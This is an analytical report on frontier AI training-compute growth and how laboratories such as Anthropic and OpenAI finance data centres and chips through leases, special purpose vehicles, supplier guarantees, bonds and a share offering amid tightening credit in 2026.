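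The trend comes from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis of models that were among the ten largest of their time. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, but about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The later figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers it to 3.3-fold. Compute for large language models grew faster until they caught up with the rest of the field around 2020, and about fivefold a year after that. Epoch AI summarised all this as four- to fivefold annual growth. To check this range, it projected forward from GPT-3 to the release of GPT-4, which gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the lower rate and 3 × 10²⁵ at the higher one. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵.

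Longer training runs explain much of the difference from Nesov's figure, because they add compute and amortised cost without requiring a larger system. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier language models' training runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, while Nesov assumed 3.5 months throughout. Multiplying his 3.55 by 1.4 gives about five. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Going from 3.5 months to nine would be a one-time 2.6-fold increase in compute, equal to 2.8 years of growth on the plateau.

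Nesov counted operations on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on less precise 8-bit numbers, and each one still counts as a FLOP. If a developer switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training between 2022 and 2026, its training compute would grow by a further 1.19-fold a year. Utilisation has also improved by about 1.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, although only 22 models had usable figures.

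Together, these three effects would raise growth from 3.55-fold to about 6.5-fold, more than Epoch AI has observed. The most likely reason is that the systems behind released models have grown more slowly than the largest systems. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to yearly increases of 1.69-fold in the number of chips, 1.41-fold in the speed of each chip, and 1.53-fold in the length of runs. The first two imply that the total speed of the systems used for leading models grew only 2.4-fold a year. These figures cover an earlier period than Nesov's, and some are missing for many models, so the comparison is rough.

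The November 2026 dashboard still shows training compute growing fivefold a year, but it shows costs growing 3.5-fold a year, well above the 2.4-fold that Cottier and colleagues found for models released up to the end of 2023. Longer training runs explain most of the gap between the dashboard's cost figure and Nesov's figure of 2.35-fold a year for systems. With runs lengthening 1.4-fold a year, the two combine to 3.3-fold.

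It is unclear whether the fivefold rate has held over the past year and a half, because developers have mostly stopped publishing the details needed to estimate training compute. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That matches fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 and is about 60% of what fivefold growth would have produced. Nobody has publicly confirmed a run near the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov thought Abilene would make possible.

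### The projection against 2026

Data centres are easier to observe than training runs because satellites can photograph them. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had the computing power of 1.02 million H100s, about 7% less than Nesov had projected. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, had 1.48 million, about a third more than the projection. Epoch AI found in June that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, which matches the growth between Nesov's 2024 and 2026 systems. The largest systems of 2026 are therefore on his path or somewhat above it if a developer can use a whole site for one run, though Colossus 2 has several users, including Anthropic.

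There is less evidence on cost. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months. If the cost per megawatt stayed constant, spending on the largest site would have grown 2.3-fold a year, almost exactly Nesov's rate. The news site Aigazine reported a capital cost of $32 billion for Abilene, above Nesov's range of $22–28 billion. If that figure is right, spending grew faster than he calculated, and price-performance improved more slowly because the site cost more and has slightly less computing power than he expected.

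The laboratories' total compute has grown faster than his path for individual systems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. It expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about as fast in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a research index, reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. On these figures, the plateau had not begun by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023.

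The projects due in 2028 look weaker. In June, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which is close to Nesov's path. By late 2028, the path requires a single system of about 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing around 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists no site that large. The largest planned site it lists, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 gigawatts for computing hardware when it is finished in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. A system on Nesov's path would need three quarters of the capacity planned for all seven of OpenAI's US Stargate sites combined, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts at 20 million H100-equivalents.

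The shortfall is smaller in dollars. Comments under *Slowdown After 2028* estimate that newer data centres cost $40–50 billion per gigawatt, so Fairwater would cost roughly $90–115 billion, compared with $140 billion on the path. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, and gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build. A 5-gigawatt site could therefore still open by the end of 2028, but only if work began almost immediately or a company greatly enlarged an existing project. Nesov suggested in 2025 that 2 gigawatts was more likely for 2028, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. If he was right, the largest training systems will start to fall behind the trend in 2028, even while laboratories' total spending is still rising.

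## How AI companies pay for capacity they cannot buy outright

OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy systems of this size with their own income. Instead, they sign multi-year leases and service contracts, and lenders finance the chips and buildings because those contracts commit the companies to regular payments. This works as long as the companies' revenue grows fast enough for them to pay on time.

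### The loop from capability to revenue to compute

More capable models bring in more paying work, and the revenue supports larger orders for the chips that train and run the next models. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It rose to about $390 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Anthropic filed these figures with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the 2026 figures are unaudited.

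OpenAI's numbers are less certain because they don't come from a public filing; the company has filed for a share sale only confidentially. Its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion comes from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, according to capefearadvisors. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

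Anthropic's quarterly accounts show how much revenue accompanied each dollar of compute. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 |

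Tom's Hardware reported that the ratio had been only $0.40 at the start of 2025. Most of the growth since then came from existing customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's net revenue retention as about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second, and each dollar of compute brought in less revenue, partly because short-term capacity was expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of its rivals. That would fit the loop, since a laboratory that falls behind on capability should also fall behind on revenue. But Anthropic was also short of compute in those months, so its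 growth might have slowed even if its models had compared better.

The loop also has a delay because Anthropic orders compute far ahead. At the end of 2025, with annualised revenue of about $9 billion, it was ordering enough compute for a company several times as large. It could not pay cash and had no long record of steady profits to show a lender, so its suppliers backed the orders with their own credit.

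### The $34.5 billion TPU deal

In a deal known as Big Sky, investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 gigawatt of computing systems for Anthropic. The systems use Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps design and produce.

Anthropic first commits to leasing the racks of chips for five years. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform then borrows from the investors, buys the racks, and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The vehicle owns the racks throughout, and they serve as collateral for the debt.

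Putting the lease, the racks and the debt in a separate company makes the risk easier to judge. The lenders have a claim on one set of payments and one set of machines, and Broadcom can fix in advance when it must step in and how much it can owe. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

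The debt has three parts, or tranches, with different claims on the vehicle's money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Treasury yields are about 4%, the average rate is close to 6%. Repaying $34.5 billion at that rate in five equal annual payments would cost Anthropic about $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion in all. Each annual payment would be nearly as much as its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but only about an eighth of its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

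Tranche B pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth to A2 lenders, because they are also repaid before B lenders. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease itself or arrange for a sale of the racks. In a sale, the proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom makes up what they are still owed, to a reported maximum of $29 billion, and the B lenders get only what is left once A1 and A2 have their money back. If the whole $34.5 billion were outstanding and the racks sold for less than $30 billion,

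Broadcom's payment = the smaller of $29 billion and ($30 billion − sale price)

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |

These are upper limits, since Anthropic will have started paying off the first racks before the last ones arrive. Even so, Broadcom takes most of the loss in nearly every case, and the outcome depends mainly on what second-hand TPUs are worth. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Resale prices would probably also be low, because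 Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI has fallen and other owners are selling chips too.

Broadcom accepts this risk because it earns money on every system it sells. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks it has to offer such support to compete with Nvidia, which also helps some large buyers with financing. Epoch AI cites the B tranche as evidence that investors will lend against Anthropic's promises alone, as part of its case that financing will not hold back frontier compute in the near term. But the tranche is only 13% of the debt, and its lenders charged considerably more for it.

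### Buildings and power

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware. Fluidstack, a neocloud, will rent the data centres from them and supply the capacity to Anthropic.

| Site | Developer | Capacity for computing | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
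| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

Debt averages $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the buildings and runs up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt for the racks, or about $45 billion in total. Commenters on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated the full cost of new data centres at $40–50 billion per gigawatt, so lenders seem to be covering most of the purchase price, although the developers add some money of their own.

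At Lake Mariner, in upstate New York, Google has the role that Broadcom has for the racks. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Google's support begins only when each lease does, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to finish the buildings. They charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders, and Epoch AI suspects that possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support both contribute to the difference.

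Fluidstack's initial lease on the building at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, while Anthropic's lease on the racks runs for five. When the rack lease ends, halfway through the building lease, someone will have to keep the old chips running or pay for new ones.

### The $63 billion deal and Broadcom's loans

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Broadcom announced a second deal of the same kind, worth $63 billion. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), a new special purpose vehicle will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the debt with the first claim on the equipment, and the investment firm Blackstone is providing committed financing with the second claim.

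Broadcom's guarantee leaves 27.5% of the debt unsupported in the second deal, up from 13% in the first. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the price the equipment fetches. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Lenders therefore took on more of the risk of a default as Anthropic's revenue grew.

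Broadcom's exposure has grown too. Its maximum liability under the second deal is about $43 billion, so the two guarantees would total $72 billion if both peaked at once. Under an agreement of March 2026, Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover lease payments, through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. This could keep the lenders paid through a difficult period, but Anthropic would owe Broadcom more, and existing shareholders would own less of the company if the notes were converted.

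Google could lend another $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, for a total of $77 billion from three suppliers. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If Anthropic failed, for example, Broadcom would lose a major customer just as it had to pay out on the guarantees.

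### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments are far larger than these two deals. The 10 November version of its prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That was up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. About half, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

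Anthropic's most pressing commitments are the $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, so without growth the commitments would slightly exceed its revenue. If revenue grew 10% a quarter, they would equal 82% of it. If it grew 25% a quarter, they would equal 58%, about the same share as Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter.

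The payments then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue must grow by nearly three quarters from its current pace just to cover them, before it pays any staff. Many of the leases have not started, and under US accounting rules a lease does not count as a liability on the balance sheet until it does. These future leases, mainly for compute, rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321 billion six months later.

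Earlier reports gave a much lower total, $518 billion, because they relied on a confidential draft of the prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the original Reuters report of 29 September, breaks the figure down by supplier:

- Broadcom equipment leases: $161.2 billion
- Google: $111.1 billion
- Amazon: $110 billion
- SpaceX's xAI: up to $84.5 billion
- Microsoft: $31.4 billion
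- AMD: $20 billion

Anthropic said about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It could cancel most of the xAI agreement with 90 days' notice.

Some of these contracts had grown by November, to $121.3 billion for Google, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX, according to The Indian Express. Those increases account for about $60 billion of the difference. The later total also includes suppliers outside the original six, such as Lambda, a neocloud with a $41.3 billion contract. Anthropic left the total blank in its first public filing, so for a week news outlets published their own sums. MarketWatch's sum of $807 billion mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* pointed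 out.

Companies are adding capacity quickly with this money. The Indian Express, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the plans, reported that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027.

### The share offering

The offering closed on 20 November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this and existing shareholders received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). News outlets reported $81.3 billion when trading began, which left out 147 million extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Unlike early reports, Anthropic's list of buyers in the $26 billion private sale includes the chipmakers Micron and TSMC and leaves out Amazon.

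Anthropic therefore raised $117.6 billion before fees by selling shares, enough to cover about 20 months of commitments at the coming year's rate. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, for a total of about $264 billion. Selling shares is safer for Anthropic than borrowing because it never has to pay the money back. Anthropic also told investors that the proceeds could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of funding, which matters because much of its credit comes from companies that want it to buy their chips.

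### OpenAI's position

OpenAI is making a similar bet but has disclosed less about it. It has budgeted about $50 billion for compute in 2026, and its annualised revenue passed half that amount in February. In 2025 its operating loss was $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's loss was similar relative to revenue, at about $1.75 per dollar, but less than half as large in total.

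OpenAI also relies on partners to pay for construction. It expected to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion building plan, with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a share offering in 2026, so OpenAI still depends on private funding rounds, suppliers and lenders.

Anthropic and OpenAI may end up borrowing from the same pool. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion deal as the first on a financing platform. They want the platform to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories through 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, the chips alone for 20 gigawatts would cost about $690 billion.

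### The cone of uncertainty

At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei described the amount of compute Anthropic would need as a "cone of uncertainty". Weather forecasters draw a cone around the expected path of a hurricane, and it widens the further ahead they look. Anthropic can estimate next month's revenue fairly well, but it must order compute one or two years in advance, and the range of plausible revenue that far ahead is very wide. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and may not be able to pay if it orders too much.

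A simple model shows how cautious Anthropic has been. Suppose a dollar of capacity brings in $2 when customers use it and nothing when it stands idle, roughly the ratio of the second quarter. Each idle dollar of capacity then loses $1, and each missing dollar forgoes $1 of profit. A company that wants the highest average profit should choose the order for which

chance that demand falls below the order = loss per missing dollar ÷ (loss per missing dollar + loss per idle dollar)

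If an idle dollar of capacity does as much harm as a missing one, the company should order for the middle of the range, where demand is as likely to turn out higher as lower. Amodei said Anthropic instead plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects demand to turn out higher nine times in ten. In this model, that is the best choice only if an idle dollar does nine times as much harm as a missing one. The risk of bankruptcy that Amodei has warned of could justify such a ratio.

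Demand did turn out higher in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to $68 billion in nine months, and it had to fill the gap with costly short-term capacity. Contracts it can cancel reduce the risk of misjudging demand. Under the SpaceX agreement, Anthropic gets capacity soon and can give up most of it within three months if demand is lower than expected.

Kahn (2026) emphasised in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's other commitments are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. A rough test is to suppose that revenue stops growing and stays at $68 billion a year, while Anthropic pays its commitments on schedule and keeps spending about $22 billion a year on everything else, its third-quarter rate excluding non-cash charges for donations. By the end of 2030, it would have spent about $259 billion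 more than it earned, nearly all of the $264 billion it had after the offering.

With the money from the offering, Anthropic could therefore survive for about four years without growth if it signed no further contracts. A fall in revenue would shorten that time. Most of the past year's growth came from customers who pay by use and can cut their spending without cancelling anything, and the five largest customers supply about a quarter of revenue, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

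## Whether investors will keep supplying the money

Anthropic's share offering covered the contracts it had already signed. Further growth needs new contracts, and lenders will have to provide most of the money behind them. On 12 August 2026, before credit tightened, Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It based the argument on Anthropic's deals for chips and data centres:

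- A laboratory does not need the full price of a system, because it can lease the system and pay out of later revenue.
- Banks, insurers and private-credit funds (which lend directly to companies) will lend against a promise of those payments. They provided nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.
- Suppliers will guarantee part of the debt.
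- Rising revenue lets laboratories sign larger contracts and gives lenders more confidence in them.
- Each deal sets prices and builds a payment record, so later deals can be larger and cheaper.

The evidence comes from one unusually successful company, Anthropic. Its revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so investors who had lent to it early soon looked prudent. Their decision to lend is weaker evidence of how they would treat a lab with disappointing revenue or a builder with no revenue. Epoch AI also limited its conclusion to the near term.

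### How much money the plans require

Even the hyperscalers now need outside money. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September, compares the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. The cash flows below are derived from the paper's totals, as reported by The Irish Times (2026).

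| Year | Capex | Operating cash flow | Capex as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | $252 billion | 38% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $603 billion | 69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $801 billion | $708 billion | 113% |

Oracle's capex was on course to reach 2.4 times its cash flow in 2026, and Amazon's nearly 1.4 times. Meta's was about equal to its cash flow, while Alphabet's and Microsoft's were still slightly below theirs. Goldman Sachs was a little more optimistic in July, forecasting combined capex of $750 billion against $778 billion in cash flow, according to CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026). On either forecast, the five companies together have almost nothing left for dividends, share buybacks or debt repayments.

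Analysts expect five companies to spend a total of $1.13 trillion on capex in 2027: $322 billion at Alphabet, $299 billion at Amazon, $212 billion at Meta, $205 billion at Microsoft and $91 billion at Oracle. *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German summary of a report that the ratings agency Fitch published on 18 November, gives the figure for each company. If the companies' cash flow grows by 17% again, it will fall about $300 billion short of that spending. Fitch calculated that they would sell $280 billion of bonds if they borrowed a quarter of their capex, while Goldman expected bond sales of about $400 billion.

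These plans already imply slower growth. Capex nearly doubled in 2026, but the planned 2027 total is only about 40% higher. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing speed each year as the year before, the compute hyperscalers buy would roughly double in 2027, compared with 2.7-fold growth in 2026. The leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total.

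Capex also leaves out many of the hyperscalers' commitments. The March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper cites an estimate by the ratings agency Moody's that the hyperscalers had agreed to $970 billion of leases, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. At Meta's Hyperion site, the investment firm Blue Owl bought 80% of the project, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion towards a total cost of about $30 billion. Meta will rent the site under four-year leases that it can renew until 2049. If Meta leaves early and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. The venture borrowed at 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Meta accepted this extra cost, more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, to keep the debt off its balance sheet.

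### The comparison with railways and highways

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that 1 gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs about $41 billion. He projects that companies will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, which would cost roughly $7.5 trillion at that price. Work on another 118 gigawatts due after 2032 brings the total for 2025–2032 to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year.

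His figures changed a lot between drafts. The September figures below for earlier booms come from The Irish Times and CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

| Investment boom | Yearly share of US GDP, March draft | Yearly share of US GDP, September draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Railways, late 19th century | 2.4% | 2.2% |
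| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Telecommunications, from 1996 | 0.8% | Slightly over 1% |

AI comes first in both drafts, but its lead over railways grew from about 17% in the first to 65% in the second, six months later, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The comparison also sets projected AI spending against actual past spending, and the projection assumes that companies complete a large part of the data centres they have announced, which they may not. Still, the $801 billion of hyperscaler capex expected in 2026 is about 2.5% of US GDP, although some of it is for other purposes or other countries.

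AI data centres need to bring in revenue sooner than railways did. Railway companies could use their track for decades, but about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, which owners may have to replace after several years. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the industry will need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return. Reaching that from the roughly $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together would require growth of about 80% a year. Both companies have recently grown faster than this, but they would have to sustain that 80% rate for six years.

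### How credit tightened

Demand for hyperscaler bonds was weakening before Epoch AI published its argument. Apollo found that investors ordered nearly five dollars of bonds for every dollar on sale in February, but less than two in July. By August, hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 yielded 5.7% on average, up from 4.75% a year earlier, according to Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026). About two thirds of that increase came from a wider spread, the extra interest investors demand over US Treasury bonds. The rest came from higher Treasury yields, which raised borrowing costs for everyone.

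Companies usually sell fewer bonds when interest rates rise, which gives investors time to absorb earlier ones. Vossos (2026) reported in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that technology companies were instead selling more, because they expected AI profits to outweigh the extra interest. Other companies held back, selling $11.4 billion of bonds in the United States in one week that autumn, less than half of what dealers had expected. AI companies can therefore keep raising money for a time by offering higher interest than other borrowers will.

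The trouble spread in mid-October to CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. Its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week, and one of its unsecured bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular assets, yielded more than 15%. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post drawing on press reports, bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss payments. CoreWeave's chief executive called the price movements irrational, and the shares partly recovered after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company. They then fell again, and by mid-November had lost nearly half their value since 6 October, while a convertible bond issued in September traded at 67 cents on the dollar, according to Mint.

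The squeeze then reached larger companies. On 28 October, Bloomberg quoted a senior lender at a large European bank as saying the bank was near its limit on lending to the technology sector. Banks cap their exposure to any one industry, so borrowers cannot get past the limit by offering higher interest rates. Two days later, the ratings agency S&P Global changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertain capital spending plans. Meta kept its rating, but a negative outlook means S&P may downgrade it.

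OpenAI had trouble selling shares. By 2 November it had secured about $11 billion in commitments for a funding round and had cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) takes these figures from the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI's revenue was still growing quickly, and the company expected it to reach an annualised $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Fast growth evidently did not guarantee that investors would buy as many shares as OpenAI wanted to sell at the price it wanted.

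### What happened to AI debt issuance

In a chart in Parekh's post, worldwide AI debt issuance falls 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. The chart has no source listed, and it is unclear who first compiled the figures.

They do fit published estimates from the bank Morgan Stanley. Khaleej Times' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026) gives the bank's total as $236 billion by the end of May, and Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026) gives it as $466 billion by the end of September. That leaves $230 billion for June through September. If $113 billion of that came in June and $23 billion in September, July and August averaged $47 billion, which is plausible.

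The same estimates suggest that June was an exceptional month. Issuance from January to May also averaged about $47 billion a month, so September's issuance was half the usual monthly amount, though only a fifth of June's.

### The money that investors still supplied

Large borrowers returned to the market within weeks. In late October and early November, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, Meta $25 billion and €9 billion, Oracle $10 billion, and Alphabet €6 billion. These sales alone were more than twice the total of all AI debt sold in September.

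Elon Musk said that SpaceX had closed a $40 billion debt financing. Vossos had reported in October that SpaceX planned to borrow the money to buy Nvidia chips. Broadcom announced its $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic on 26 October, and Anthropic's record share offering followed in November. Morgan Stanley had forecast $570 billion of AI debt for the whole of 2026. The total had already passed that forecast by mid-November if all the bond sales above and the SpaceX loan count as AI debt.

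Total US bond sales by investment-grade companies (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) also set a record, reaching $1.88 trillion by 4 November, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026). The five hyperscalers accounted for about a fifth of that, and investors were still ordering more of their bonds than the companies were offering.

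Some of this borrowing may have been precautionary. Microsoft sold bonds for the first time since 2017, even though it had cash left after its capex. Oracle said in June that it would issue no more debt in 2026, but then issued more. Meta, which also planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares, said it was prudent to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital". Borrowing early makes current funding conditions look better and may leave less money for later borrowers.

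### Who can still borrow

Analysts at Bank of America said in late October that capital remained ample for investment-grade companies and for projects with supplier guarantees. That matches what happened in the autumn, when large, profitable companies paid more but still got their money, while some lenders refused to deal with weaker ones.

Higher interest rates hardly affect a company as large as Meta. On the 2056 bond it sold in November, Meta paid 2.2 percentage points more than the Treasury. That gap was about 0.9 points wider than on a comparable bond in April. On $25 billion, the extra 0.9 points comes to $225 million a year, around a thousandth of the capital spending that analysts expect from Meta in 2027.

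CoreWeave is far more sensitive to interest rates. In the second quarter it paid $640 million of interest on revenue of $2.6 billion. It had about $35.6 billion of debt, at roughly 7% a year. If it had to replace all that debt at 15%, interest would take half its revenue. At rates that high, charging more makes default more likely, so many lenders prefer not to lend at all. CoreWeave can still borrow more cheaply against specific chips and contracts, and it does not have to replace all its debt at once.

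Other neoclouds and developers were short of money too. Nebius's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said some sources of capital were "temporarily closed". Nebius had raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needed for 5 gigawatts of planned capacity. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, withdrew its share offering in October. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, put its offering on hold. The company needed $174 billion to fulfil contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, but had never completed a data centre.

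Oracle is in between. It can still sell bonds, but the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default rose from 0.43% of face value in August 2025 to a record 3.25% in October 2026. It had $125.3 billion of debt and $288 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet started.

A neocloud's shortage of money does not necessarily reduce the world's supply of compute. Huang said that neoclouds had enormous demand but little capital. If one of them cannot pay for its chips while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to Microsoft or SpaceX, so the supply of chips still limits the industry as a whole. Funding would be the limit only if chipmakers had to cut prices or production for lack of buyers. High rents for AI servers, which Mint reported in November, do not show which limit applies, because a shortage of either chips or money could cause them.

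### How trouble at a supplier reaches a laboratory

A laboratory that signs a contract with a neocloud or developer is often buying capacity that does not exist yet. The supplier borrows against the contract, typically in stages, to pay for the building, the power connection and finally the chips. If lenders stop after the first stage, the laboratory is left with a contract for a half-finished site. It can look for another supplier, but a new site takes about two years to build, and most running capacity is already committed to other customers.

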